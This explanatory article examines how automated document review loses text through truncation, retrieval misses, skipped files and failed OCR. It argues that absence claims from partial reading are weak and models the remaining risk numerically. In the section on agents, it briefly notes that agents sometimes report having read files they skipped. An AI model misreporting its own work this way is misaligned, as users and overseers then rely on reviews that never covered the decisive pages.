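# Can automated document review be trusted to reach binding conclusions from partial text?

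## How automated document review works and when its conclusion is binding

Automated document review uses software to read documents and judge whether they meet a rule, contain a term or belong in a category. Companies use it on supplier contracts and insurance policies, lenders on loan files, and public bodies on grants. Older tools matched keywords or sorted documents with small classifiers. Many newer ones use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces an answer to a question about a passage.

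The appeal of automated document review is that it can handle large volumes of text. *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (Atri, 2026) describes compliance teams that have to justify decisions spanning hundreds to thousands of pages of contracts, policies and email, and that still do much of the searching by hand. Software is far quicker, but its answer depends on which part of the material it received, and that part can be much smaller than the user supposes.

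### One contract, from file to verdict

In an invented example, a buyer's policy requires every services agreement to oblige the supplier to insure against data breaches. One such agreement is 300 pages long, and the required clause is on page 260, in a schedule. Language models process text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* gives a rule of thumb that 128,000 tokens make roughly 200 pages, so the agreement is about 190,000 tokens long.

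The first step is extraction, which turns the file into plain text. A scanned page needs optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts a picture of a page into letters. Products differ in what they accept. According to Microsoft's *Requirements and limitations for prebuilt document processing*, its contract model takes PDFs of up to 2,000 pages and under 50 MB, in English only. ChatGPT reads the images in a PDF on its Enterprise plan. For other document types, and on every other plan, OpenAI states that it extracts the digital text and discards the images, so an insurance certificate pasted into a Word file as a picture would be discarded.

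Next the system has to fit the text into the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. The crudest method is truncation, which keeps a fixed number of tokens from the start and drops the rest. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (Khan and T, 2026) describes an example. Laya, a small public model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text, has a window of 512 tokens in its standard release. The question and answer options go in first, the document fills the remaining space, and the software cuts any excess from the end. With a short question, that leaves room for 350 to 400 words, less than a page of the agreement. In July 2025 Microsoft documented a looser cutoff of 64,000 characters for every file handled by its unstructured document-processing model in SharePoint, its document store. That is perhaps 10,000 words, which would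 cut our agreement off a little after page 20.

The alternative, called retrieval, is to split the text into overlapping chunks and use a search to choose among them. OpenAI's published defaults for file search in its Assistants interface were chunks of 800 tokens, each sharing 400 with its neighbour so that a sentence on a boundary appears whole in one of them. By default, the model received at most 20 chunks, which hold no more than 16,000 tokens, about a twelfth of the agreement. The search typically compares both keywords and meaning. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide gives an example in which the best match shares no words with the query, so a search for data-breach insurance may well find a clause about "cover for security incidents" if the clause ranks high enough. The guide sets a default of 10 results per search and a maximum of 50.

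ChatGPT Enterprise, as OpenAI documented it in June 2026, uses both methods. It gives the model the first 110,000 tokens of a single long document and puts the rest only in a search index. For the agreement, that means the model receives roughly the first 170 pages directly, and page 260 reaches it only if a search retrieves it. GPT-series models run one search per prompt, while o-series models typically run two or three and can adjust each search based on the previous results. With several files, the system divides 55,000 tokens evenly among them, then another 55,000 in proportion to how much of each file remains. If there were ten contracts of 20,000 tokens each, the model would directly receive 11,000 tokens from each, a little over half.

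A model can misread text that is in its input. Anthropic's *Context windows* page says that accuracy and recall degrade as the input grows. Microsoft's *How reference and document lengths affect Copilot responses* says that its assistant sometimes considers only the beginning of a document, and that language models tend to give less weight to the middle of a long file. These errors need to be counted separately from errors caused by missing text, because a better model may correct a misreading but cannot read pages that are not in its input.

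The output may be a sentence, a yes or no, or a score. Atri uses scores. The system pairs one clause with one rule and estimates the probability *p* that the clause satisfies the rule. The outcome is "auto-noncompliant" if *p* is below a lower threshold and "auto-compliant" if it is above an upper one, and a person reviews anything in between. Atri sets the thresholds on validation data to give as many clauses as possible an automatic outcome while keeping the error rate among those clauses at or below 2 percent. This is a sensible way to handle doubt about a clause the system has scored, but a clause that never entered the system has no score, so its absence cannot send anything to human review.

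### Four ways text goes unread

Truncation is the easiest of the four to detect, because the software that cuts the text can measure how much it removed. Some interfaces return an error instead of cutting. Anthropic's does so if the input alone exceeds the context window. OpenAI's does so by default, but an optional setting, described in the *Module* reference for OpenAI's Ruby library, drops the earliest items of the conversation until the rest fits. An error doesn't fully protect the reader, because a developer may respond by shortening the text and sending it again.

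Other systems cut the text and record that they did. Laya's software records a "truncated" flag beside each answer, but according to Khan and T the flag doesn't change the answer or raise a warning. Azure AI Search, a Microsoft service that builds search indexes, indexes between 32,000 and 16 million characters per document, depending on the pricing tier, and omits the rest. It puts a warning in the indexer's execution history, where an administrator can look it up, and continues indexing. Someone who later queries the index has no reason to check that history. Veritas' *Document indexing limitations in the eDiscovery Platform* describes a more helpful practice in legal disclosure software, which labels an email "Crawler Truncated" if its body exceeds 512 KB.

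A retrieval miss occurs when the passage is in the index but the search does not return it. An ordinary search gives no sign of the miss, because it returns its best ten or twenty chunks whether or not the decisive one is among them. A clause that ranked twenty-first is absent from the results, just as a clause that does not exist would be. OpenAI offers customers a sample instruction telling the model to reply "No information found" if it cannot find the answer in the document. A reader of that reply can't tell whether the document lacks the information or the search missed it. Anthropic and OpenAI also describe the risk differently. Anthropic's *Retrieval augmented generation (RAG) for projects* (2026) says that Claude switches to retrieval automatically when a project's files approach the context limit, shows an indicator that the mode is on, and keeps accuracy consistent with reading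 everything at once. OpenAI is more guarded about its own product, saying that search works well for specific questions but can struggle to summarise a very large document or compare several documents.

Sometimes the system never receives the document. The connector described in Salesforce's *Microsoft SharePoint Unstructured (Documents) Limitations and Troubleshooting* skips files that fail its rules on format, size or age, and logs that it did so. But a side letter that stays in someone's inbox leaves no log entry. Failed OCR has a similar effect because the system receives the file without its text. In *SharePoint OCR inconsistently processing scanned documents with identical format and ingestion process*, George of Workscene (2026) asked on a Microsoft forum why only some of his firm's scans were searchable. A Microsoft moderator answered that OCR can fail or skip a file with no visible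 error, warning or status, and that customers have no log to consult. A forum reply is weaker evidence than formal documentation, but this one matches what the customer had observed.

The fourth cause of unread text is that agents, language models that act in steps with tools, choose which files to open. *Dissecting Claude Code's RAG Mechanism*, by the blogger finisky, gives the example of a coding agent that lists eight files by name, finds a keyword in three of them and opens one. This is efficient and suits many tasks. The tool log shows which files the agent opened, but its final report may not mention the others, and agents sometimes report having read files they skipped. Some products prevent agents from skipping files. In Unique AI's *Upload & Chat*, for example, the agent cannot choose to ignore a file that the user has attached. Large files still go through retrieval there, however,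 so parts of them may go unread.

Larger context windows have done the most to reduce truncation. The current Claude models listed by Anthropic take a million tokens, five times the length of the example agreement. But a single request is limited to 600 PDF pages, which a thick loan file can exceed. The other three causes remain. Products still use retrieval when collections exceed the window, and no window size helps when nobody uploaded a document or an agent skipped a file. A successful upload is also little evidence that the model received the full text. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* lists a limit of 2 million tokens per text file, about eighteen times what the Enterprise version puts directly in the model's context.

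### Advisory, default and binding conclusions

Suppose the system reports that the agreement contains no data-breach insurance. The report is advisory if a person then examines the agreement and decides what to do. It is a default conclusion if it takes effect unless someone steps in. For example, the buyer's payment system might suspend the supplier in ten days unless a manager objects. The report is binding if it affects someone's rights, money or obligations without a person first examining the material and making a fresh decision.

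Those labels describe what people do with a conclusion, regardless of the wording on the screen. Suppose the tool's makers call every flag "for guidance only". A contract manager receives 400 flags in a week, pastes them into a spreadsheet and forwards it to procurement, which sends out termination notices. Several people have handled the flag, but none of them has opened page 260. The conclusion was binding under the definition above, even though nobody decided to make it so. It is also an open question whether staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs checked the flags thoroughly enough when a tool marked contracts for cancellation.

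An automated tool's conclusion can also be binding, though less visibly, for documents that pass. If the tool sends only suspected problems to a person, its finding of "no problem" is final for every other document, and the firm signs or pays based on that result. Software can therefore decide most of an organisation's files even when a person checks every flag.

### Counting the errors

Four terms describe most of what people measure about these systems. In a made-up example, a tool checks 1,000 agreements for a missing insurance clause, and a careful reading of every page has shown that 100 of them lack it.

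| | Clause really missing | Clause present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool reports it missing | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Tool reports no problem | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If a set of documents contains 100 real problems and a review tool makes 120 reports, 80 of them correct, the 40 incorrect reports are false positives and the 20 problems it missed are false negatives. Recall is the share of real problems that the tool finds, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, here 80 of 120, or about 67 percent.

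Overall accuracy is 94 percent, which is higher than either figure but less useful to a buyer, because a tool that never reported anything would score 90 percent. Accuracy becomes more misleading as the thing sought becomes rarer. In the contract data that Atri uses, only about 0.6 percent of the pairs of rule and clause are positive, so a system that always answered "noncompliant" would be wrong on only about 0.6 percent of all pairs. It would meet a 2 percent error cap despite having a recall of zero.

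Unread text can cause both false positives and false negatives. If a clause is on an unread page, the tool reports a breach that does not exist when the rule requires the clause, and misses a real breach when the rule forbids it. A test can reveal these errors only if its documents are long enough for some text to be cut. Khan and T note that ordinary testing on short texts would never have revealed the cut they examine.

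### Three positions on who may decide

One view is that an automated conclusion may stand if the system's measured error rate is no higher than that of the people who would otherwise do the work. A supplier wrongly cut off is harmed just as much when a tired employee makes the mistake, and requiring human review where humans err more often leads to more wrong decisions, made later and at greater expense. On this view, unread text needs no special rule, since people skim schedules too. The error rate will include mistakes caused by unread text, provided the test files are as long and as incomplete as the real ones. However, an average error rate can hide errors that fall mostly on one group. A system that cuts off the text at page 170 will fail on every agreement that puts its insurance terms at the back, and the suppliers who use that template will bear nearly all of the errors.

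A more restrictive view allows automated conclusions to stand only for questions specified in advance, and only where coverage, the share of the relevant material that the system received, is known. Atri's design is similar in spirit, since its rules are explicit, doubtful scores go to a person, and an outside expert can rerun the process and get identical results. A finding that the agreement names a governing law could rest on the quoted clause, while a finding that it contains no insurance clause would require a record that the system received all 300 pages. This approach takes effort because somebody has to write the questions and keep that record, and the unusual files that take lawyers longest may never qualify. Coverage is also hard to establish from the input alone, because the system can't tell how many side letters were left out.

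Others hold that a person must always decide, whether or not people are more accurate, because somebody has to answer for a decision that deprives another party of money or rights, give reasons for it and listen to objections. A person leafing through the agreement may also notice something nobody thought to ask about, such as an amendment on page 290 that replaces the whole schedule. They still accept software for finding passages and drafting. Atri reports that compliance teams mostly use chat assistants this way already, with humans still responsible for verifying each clause. Requiring a person to decide is expensive, and only worthwhile if that person really examines the material. A reviewer with 400 flags to clear by Friday may not, and one who sees only the passages that the search step returned is missing the same evidence as the software.

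## What can be inferred from part of a document

A reviewer who has read only part of a contract can safely make presence claims about it but can rarely make absence claims. A presence claim is a claim that the document contains something, such as a clause naming the governing law, and one passage is enough to support it. An absence claim is a claim that the document does not contain something, and supporting it requires checking every page where that thing might be. "This agreement complies with our policy" is usually an absence claim, because it means that no clause breaks the policy.

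### When "not found" justifies "no"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives the example of a travel agent who searches a flight database, sees no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk, and tells the client that there is none. The agent doesn't strictly know this, but assumes that the database lists every flight, which logicians call the closed-world assumption. That may be reasonable for a flight database. A review tool that receives 170 pages of a 300-page agreement and reports "no insurance clause" is also assuming that its text is complete, which is false because 130 pages are missing.

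Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, define when failing to find something justifies answering "no". The evidence must be complete for its own scope, and that scope must include everything the question asks about. Otherwise the right answer is "unknown". In their example, someone asks whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The top 20 results of a keyword search can't justify a "no", because they cover only some of the papers. A complete index of the main track can't either, because the paper may have been in another track. The same mistake is easy to make with contracts. Someone who has read all of a master agreement still can't say that the deal contains no cap on liability if there is also an order form they haven't read.

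Language models don't reliably limit "no" answers to cases where the evidence is complete. Min and colleagues gave three small models pairs of cases with the same question and the same listed facts, which differed only in whether the evidence covered the question. With a plain prompt, the models answered "no" in 37 to 76 percent of the cases where the right answer was "unknown". Stating the rule in the prompt reduced this to between 13 and 45 percent. An added instruction to default to "unknown" reduced it again, but the models then gave fewer "no" answers when complete evidence justified them. Larger models may well do better, but these test cases included some indication of how complete the evidence was, which truncated contracts often lack.

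Even when a system has the full text, it judges absence less reliably than presence. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this using notes of medical consultations and flawed copies in which a fact had been removed, added or altered. Language models scored the notes against the transcripts. They scored the flawed note below the sound one in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63 percent when one had been removed, where chance would give 50 percent. The researchers attribute this to an omission leaving no text to point at. Results improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, but even the more sensitive version of this method caught only about 37 percent of the notes with omissions. For compliance work, this favours a list of specific checks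 over a general question such as "is anything missing?".

### How an unread clause overturns a finding

After reading part of a document, a reviewer can safely say that something is present only if the claim is about the wording. Compliance depends on what the parties have to do, which a passage elsewhere can change. In an invented example, a buyer's policy requires the supplier to carry at least £1 million of insurance against loss of the buyer's data. The table lists the contract's four relevant passages in order, with the verdict a reviewer would reach after reading up to each one.

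| Passage | Text | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 3 | The Supplier shall hold £2 million of insurance against any Security Incident. | Complies |
| Clause 11 | "Security Incident" means unauthorised entry to the Supplier's premises. | Does not comply |
| Schedule 2 | The Supplier shall also hold £2 million of insurance against loss of the Buyer's data. | Complies |
| Amendment 1 | Schedule 2 is deleted. | Does not comply |

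A reviewer who stops at clause 3 or at Schedule 2 clears a contract that breaks the policy. One who stops at clause 11 gets the right answer by luck, because without the amendment the same reviewer would have reported a supplier who had the required cover. Unread text can therefore make an adverse finding wrong too, even when the finding rests on a clause that the reviewer found and understood.

In classical logic, a valid conclusion stays valid whatever premises are added, a property called monotony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes logics for reasoning that lacks this property, in which people withdraw conclusions when they learn more. For example, someone who knows that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety presumably flies, then withdraws that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Contracts often require this kind of reasoning by design, since drafters state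 a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another.

In *COMPACT*, Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) sort the links between clauses into six types. One clause can define a term used in another, or it can complement the other clause, make an exception to it, depend on it, conflict with it, or precede it in a sequence. From 633 contracts, they built 4,700 scenarios that each depend on several clauses, and asked models whether the conduct described complied, did not comply or fell outside the clauses. Before training on the task, five small models scored between 34 and 57 percent, compared with about a third for guessing. The researchers had given the models the relevant clauses, so the models made these errors on text they already had. A system that also has to find the relevant clauses can miss some of them.

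Sometimes passages in the same document can't be reconciled. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a benchmark of discrepancies in contracts, includes an example where Section 2 defines a shareholder as anyone with at least 5 percent of the equity and Section 7 defines one as anyone with voting rights. Someone who has voting rights but only 3 percent of the equity is a shareholder under Section 7 only. A reviewer who has seen just one of these sections will have a clear answer about whether that person is a shareholder, and no reason to doubt it.

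Contract law also requires clauses to be read in context. The Principles of International Commercial Contracts, model rules published by UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental organisation, require interpreters to read terms in light of the whole contract. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law excerpted in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, extends the principle to all writings that are part of the same transaction. In an opinion published by the State of Minnesota, an appeals court construed four documents together, including a memorandum of understanding and a change order, although no single document was signed by all three parties. Such documents may also rank above or below one another, and according to Trans-Lex's *Context-oriented interpretation*, a commentary on commercial law principles, they may or may not state their order of priority.

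A schedule can affect how a clause is read, as it did in the UK Supreme Court case *Wood v Capita Insurance Services Limited* (2017). Capita had bought a company that sold motor insurance, learned that its staff had misled customers, and reported this to the regulator. It agreed to compensate the customers and claimed the money from the sellers under clause 7.11, an indemnity for losses from mis-selling. The court held that the indemnity covered only losses arising from a claim or complaint, so Capita's own report did not trigger it. The judges relied on the wording of the clause and on Schedule 4, where the sellers had given wide warranties that expired after two years. Given those warranties, a narrow indemnity with no time limit made commercial sense. A reviewer who saw only clause 7.11 would have lacked that argument and would not have known that Schedule 4 offered another route to compensation,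 which Capita had apparently let lapse.

Some unread pages matter more than others. The UK Supreme Court said that the weight given to context depends on the nature, formality and quality of the drafting, and most pages of most contracts have no bearing on insurance. The risk of leaving pages unread depends on how likely they are to change the conclusion.

### The risk that remains after a clean result

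Suppose a policy forbids automatic renewal and, judging by past files, one agreement in five contains a clause that breaks this rule. A system reads the first tenth of each of 1,000 agreements and misses nothing in the text it reads. If the clauses are spread evenly through the text, it finds 20 of the 200 bad agreements. It reports no problem in the other 980, but 180 of those are bad. An agreement with no reported problem therefore has an 18.4 percent chance (180 in 980) of breaking the rule, compared with 20 percent before the review.

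The general formula uses three quantities. The prior chance of a problem is *p*, coverage is *c*, and recall on the text read is *r*. The system finds a problem if the clause is in the text it received and it recognises the clause there, which has probability *cr*. Bad agreements with a clean result therefore make up a share *p*(1 − *cr*) of the total. All the good agreements, a share of 1 − *p*, get a clean result too. Dividing the bad ones by all the clean results gives:

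remaining risk = *p*(1 − *cr*) / [*p*(1 − *cr*) + (1 − *p*)] = *p*(1 − *cr*) / (1 − *pcr*)

The formula assumes that each bad agreement contains one decisive clause, that this clause is equally likely to be anywhere in the document, and that the system never reports a problem that isn't there. With *p* at 0.2, it gives these results for 1,000 agreements:

| Coverage | Recall on text read | Bad agreements found (of 200) | Clean results | Remaining risk |
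|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 20 | 980 | 18.4% |
| 90% | 100% | 180 | 820 | 2.4% |
| 90% | 60% | 108 | 892 | 10.3% |
| 100% | 60% | 120 | 880 | 9.1% |

A system that reads the whole document with 60 percent recall leaves nearly four times the risk of one that reads nine tenths of it with perfect recall. A system with 90 percent coverage and 60 percent recall misses 92 bad agreements, 20 because the clause was in the unread tenth and 72 because it failed to recognise a clause it had read. Supplying the missing pages would help this system much less than improving its recall. These recall figures are invented, and real ones have to come from tests on complete documents.

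The same formula gives the chance that an agreement contains a clause the policy requires when the system has not found it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 agreements contain the required data-breach insurance clause, and the system reads the first 170 of 300 pages of each without error. It finds the clause in 510 agreements and reports it missing from the other 490. In 390 of those 490, about 80 percent, the clause is on a later page. If every report of a missing clause led to a termination notice, about four in five notices would be wrong.

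Real contracts don't fit the assumptions neatly. Position matters because schedules and amendments come last. If half of the forbidden clauses were in the final tenth of the agreement, reading the first nine tenths perfectly would leave a risk of 11.1 percent rather than 2.4 percent. A verdict may also depend on several passages, as in the insurance table. If four passages are each equally likely to be anywhere, nine tenths of the text will contain all four only 66 percent of the time. Other departures from the assumptions lower the risk. If a bad agreement has its problem in three separate places and any one is enough to reveal it, reading half the text perfectly leaves a risk of 3 percent, compared with 11 percent for a single clause.

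A clean result is also worthless if the system could not have reported the problem. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (Tekin, 2026) evaluated a public model for extracting clauses from contracts. The contracts used to set the reporting threshold contained no examples of source-code escrow clauses, so the system returned nothing for that clause type on any of the 102 test contracts. It raised no false alarms, but it missed all five relevant passages in the one contract that had them. In this case *r* is zero, so under the formula a clean result leaves the risk unchanged.

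### When recall is a guess

The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, shows the effect that overestimating recall can have. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) represented the wreck's possible positions by 75,000 points. After each failed search, they multiplied each point's probability by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the results to add up to one. This is the general form of the remaining-risk formula, in which each location can have its own probability and recall.

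In the summer of 2009, two ships had listened for the beacons attached to the flight recorders. The team put the chance of detecting a beacon close to the ships' paths at 0.77. They combined two estimates, 0.92 if the beacons failed independently and 0.72 if they always survived or failed together, and gave more weight to the lower one. The wreck was in an area the ships had covered thoroughly. The searchers later recovered one beacon, which gave no signal even with a full battery, so the real chance of detection there was probably close to zero.

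The team doubted the beacons and drew a second map assuming they had failed. That map gave the wreck's actual position a high probability. The searchers found the wreck in April 2011, after a week's search. According to a published *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), they would not have found it if they had treated the area as already cleared.

Repeated checks of a document can miss the same problems. Two independent readings with a recall of 0.6 each would together find 84 percent of the problems and reduce the remaining risk from 9.1 to 3.8 percent. If the same model reads the text twice and misses the same clauses both times, the risk stays at 9.1 percent. The reading may also have failed for a reason nobody noticed, such as OCR that returned blank pages. After aircraft and ships searched the surface for almost six days without finding debris,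 Stone and colleagues allowed for this kind of failure by assuming a 70 percent chance that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. The figure was subjective, but leaving it out would have meant assuming that chance was zero.

### Random samples and fixed cuts

Statisticians use the "rule of three" to draw conclusions from partial data, and it seems to offer a way to judge unread text. If a reviewer checks *n* randomly chosen items and finds no problems, the rate of problems in the whole collection is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. If a share *q* of the items were bad, the chance of drawing *n* good ones in a row would be (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *q* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

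If a firm picks 300 of its 10,000 supplier agreements at random, has people read them carefully in full, and finds no forbidden clause, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent of its agreements contain one. But there could still be nearly 100 bad agreements, and the firm can't rule out a forbidden clause in any particular one of the 9,700 unread agreements. Smaller samples support much weaker conclusions. Tekin's system raised no false alarms on the 19 test contracts without a governing-law clause, yet the upper limit on its false-alarm rate, calculated with a slightly different formula, was about 16.8 percent.

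The rule only works if the pages are chosen at random, so it fails when the software cuts the text at a fixed point. The first 30 pages of a 300-page agreement usually contain the parties and the main terms, but never the schedules at the back. Those 30 pages can be clean even if every page of the schedules has a problem. Reading the first 30 pages of a thousand agreements doesn't help, because the cut removes the schedules every time.

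Choosing 30 pages at random avoids that bias, but the rule still can't establish that the agreement has no bad pages. It only limits the share of bad pages to at most 10 percent, or 30 pages, and a decisive clause may take up only one. The sample would miss that page nine times in ten. To have a 95 percent chance of including it, the reviewer would have to read 285 pages. Sampling is good for estimating rates, where one more bad item makes little difference, but the verdict on a contract can depend on a single sentence.

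Random selection still has an advantage over truncation to the same length. The remaining-risk formula assumes that the decisive clause is equally likely to be anywhere in the document. Random selection works equally well wherever the drafters put the clause, so 10 percent coverage gives a 10 percent chance of including it. With truncation, the chance depends on where the template places the clause. But random pages also separate rules from their exceptions, so it is usually better to sample whole documents.

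Ten well-chosen chunks may be more likely to include the decisive clause than the first hundred pages, so retrieval fits neither description. The share of the text retrieved is a poor guide to that likelihood. For retrieval, *c* in the formula should be the chance that the search returns the decisive clause, measured on documents where the answer is already known.

### When to stop reading

*Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) describes how an AI search agent must repeatedly decide whether it has enough evidence, should search again or should decline to answer. A simple economic rule is to keep reading while the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the cost of reading.

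If wrongly clearing an agreement costs £50,000, and finishing the reading costs a fixed £500 because someone has to request and scan the missing part, stopping early makes sense only when the remaining risk is below 1 percent. With a prior chance of 20 percent that the agreement should not be cleared, and a reviewer that misses nothing in the pages it reads, reaching that threshold takes about 96 percent coverage, or 288 of 300 pages. At 90 percent coverage, the expected loss from stopping is about £1,220, more than twice the cost of finishing.

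This threshold depends on the cost being fixed. Software that charges by the token comes close to charging the same for every page instead. If reading the whole agreement costs £500 at a flat rate per page, the last 12 pages cost £20, and the expected loss from skipping them is still nearly £500. The risk in the unread pages and the cost of reading them shrink together, so under the formula's assumptions it is worth reading either the whole agreement or none of it. If only one agreement in a thousand had the problem, for example, the expected loss before reading anything would be £50, and spending £500 to avoid it would be wasteful.

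Imperfect recall complicates the rule because reading the rest of the document removes only part of the risk. With 90 percent coverage and 60 percent recall, the expected loss is about £5,160. Reading the last tenth reduces that by about £670, so it is still worth spending £500 to read it. But most of the loss comes from text the system has already read, and reducing that part requires a better reader or a second one that makes different mistakes.

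The loss should also include harm to other people. If a contract ends because a review wrongly reports a missing clause, the supplier bears much of the cost, and a buyer that counts only its own costs will stop reading too early. Some fields also have their own rules, such as the standards auditors follow on missing evidence.

*Knowing When to Yield* (2026) describes a similar rule for an agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household explored through text commands. When a user corrects the agent, it compares the risks of accepting the correction, rejecting it and asking for clarification. It looks further only if the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks. It may conclude that an object is not in a container only after opening the container and receiving a complete list of its contents, and it infers nothing about other containers. A document system could apply the same test to a schedule if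 it had confirmation that it had received all of it.

Often nobody can estimate *p* or *r* reliably. The Certify method in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* doesn't need these estimates. It breaks a question into requirements, searches for each in turn, and links every passage it finds to the requirement it supports. On three question-answering benchmarks, it was more accurate than ordinary search agents at determining whether the evidence was enough. The method should suit compliance questions whose parts people can list in advance, but it gives less protection against an exception that nobody listed.

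### The case for partial reading

A reviewer does not need to read the whole document when the answer has a known place. A loan form has a box for the interest rate, and a contract normally names its parties on the first page. If the answer can only be in one place, reading all of that place is enough, even if hundreds of pages remain. Min and colleagues use this principle in tests based on real drug labels. A reader who has the complete "Warnings and Precautions" section can justify answering "no" to a question about that section, but a reader who has only one numbered subsection cannot. The headings and boundaries in the text let a reader tell which they have. An agreement on the buyer's own template offers similar certainty if someone has confirmed that the supplier did not alter it. Amendments need a separate check because they can change a term whose original place is known.

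Reviewers can also find more problems in the same number of pages by reading only part of each document. In the example of 1,000 agreements, 200 of them bad, suppose reviewers can read 30,000 pages in total. They could read 100 agreements in full and find about 20 bad ones. But if half of the forbidden clauses are in the first 30 pages, reading those pages of every agreement would find 100. This is a strong argument for skimming to find problems, but not for approving the rest, because 100 of the 900 agreements with a clean result would still be bad.

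The case for relying on part of a document is strongest when the tool is only sorting and its mistakes are cheap to undo. A tool might read two pages of each incoming contract and send it to the insurance, property or employment team. If forwarding a misdirected contract costs £5 and reading it in full costs £500, full reading would be more expensive even if the tool were always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar view from the philosopher John Horty about a disputed kind of inference. He accepts such conclusions where drawing them is valuable relative to the harm mistakes would do, and avoids them "when the cost of error rises". By the same reasoning, a search for forbidden clauses can stop at the first one it finds if the only result is that a person examines the agreement.

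Such sorting is reversible in practice only if somebody is in a position to notice a mistake. The property team will notice if it receives an insurance contract. But when the tool wrongly passes an agreement without review, nobody is in a position to catch the mistake, and it costs the full £50,000 of a wrong clearance.

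## Experiments that cut, withhold or delete text

Someone reviewing a real contract rarely learns what they missed, because nobody knows in advance where the decisive clause is. Researchers therefore build documents with the answer in a known place, then cut the text off before the answer, withhold the passage that contains it, or delete it. The results give rough values for the quantities in the remaining-risk formula and show whether a system gives any sign that its evidence is incomplete.

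### A model that reads 512 tokens

Khan and T, who work at Intel, tested Laya, the small multiple-choice model that drops any text beyond its window. They took 177 short texts with known labels, such as a customer comment that Laya had to classify as positive, negative or neutral. In the main test, they buried each text in filler about room bookings and expense claims to make a document of about 1,800 tokens, and varied where the text began. They also widened the window in steps from 512 to 2,048 tokens. The experiment used three versions of Laya: the released model, one trained further on short texts, and one trained further on a mixture that included long documents. Together, they answered 93,275 requests across all the tests.

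When the whole text lay outside the window, the released model, Laya, was right 26.4 percent of the time. Random guessing among the options would have scored 27.0 percent, and always choosing each question's most common label 35.6 percent. Laya scored below the second figure because it defaults to one answer. Given only filler, it chose the same sentiment label 91 percent of the time, and that label was right for only a quarter of the comments. Errors of this kind don't cancel out. If a compliance tool's default answer were "complies", it would pass nearly every agreement whose decisive clause it never received.

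The score drops abruptly at the edge of the window. With a 512-token window, the version trained on long documents scored 75 percent when the text began at token 400 and 28 percent when it began at token 500. It scored 48 percent when the cut left only 40 percent of the text.

Laya also did badly on text it had received. The released model scored 60.5 percent when the text came at the start of the document and 38.4 percent when it followed 100 tokens of filler, even with a window that held the whole document. Across all positions, it scored 38.5 percent on text inside the window, only 12 points more than on text outside it. Truncation therefore does not explain most of this model's errors. The version trained on long documents scored 68.4 percent inside the window, so truncation lowered its score far more.

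Khan and T ran a test that resembles the problem of a late amendment. They put two comments with different labels in the same document, 900 tokens apart. With a 512-token window, which excluded the second comment, the released model's answer matched the first comment's label in 84 percent of cases. With both comments in the window, it matched the first in 71 percent of cases and the second in only 28 percent. When the comments were adjacent, it matched the second in 68 percent. A wider window can therefore include an amendment, but the model may still follow the clause that the amendment replaces. The test used only 80 pairs, and the comments merely disagreed, whereas an amendment states that it overrides the earlier text.

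### Confidence and the truncation flag

A system like Atri's, which sends doubtful scores to a person, would offer some protection against truncation if the model became less confident when text was missing. But the released Laya model's mean confidence was 0.57 both when it had received the evidence and when the cut had removed it.

Khan and T also measured this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the chance that the model's confidence is lower for a randomly chosen request with the evidence missing than for a randomly chosen request with the evidence present, counting a tie as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The released model scored 0.50.

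The version trained on long documents averaged 0.55, but its scores varied widely between questions. It scored 0.77 on hardware faults, so low confidence was some help in detecting missing evidence. Its score on sentiment was 0.24, which means the model was usually more confident when the evidence was missing.

In practice, a firm would set a threshold and accept only answers that scored above it. At a threshold of 0.9, 18 percent of the long-document version's accepted answers were wrong when it had received the evidence. When it had not, 59 percent of its answers still passed the threshold, and 65 percent of those were wrong. A firm that chose the threshold using short test documents would have no warning of the higher error rate.

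The truncation flag does better because the software sets it by comparing lengths, without relying on the model. It is on whenever the software has dropped any text, so it never misses a harmful cut, but it is also on when the dropped text was irrelevant. In these tests, two thirds of the flagged requests still included all of their evidence. That share depends on how the researchers built the documents and would differ in real files. Khan and T recommend rereading a flagged document with a larger window or another method rather than simply rejecting it.

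### Wider windows, long training texts and scanning

How much a wider window helps depends on whether the model can use the extra text, as the changes in accuracy below show.

| Change | Released model | Trained on short texts | Trained on long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window widened from 512 to 2,048 tokens | +6.2 points | +3.4 points | +21.6 points |
| Scanning in place of reading only the start | +11.9 points | +12.9 points | Not tested |

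Training on long documents, rather than on short texts alone, improved accuracy by 27.6 points on text inside the window. On text outside the window, the gain was 0.1 points, well within chance variation.

Even the gain inside the window depended on the filler. It was 19.2 points for office notices like those in the training documents and 13.2 points for encyclopedia sentences. When the filler came from other classification tasks and resembled the text that Laya had to judge, the gain disappeared (−2.0 points). Contracts are probably closer to this last case, since most of the text around an insurance clause is other clauses in the same style.

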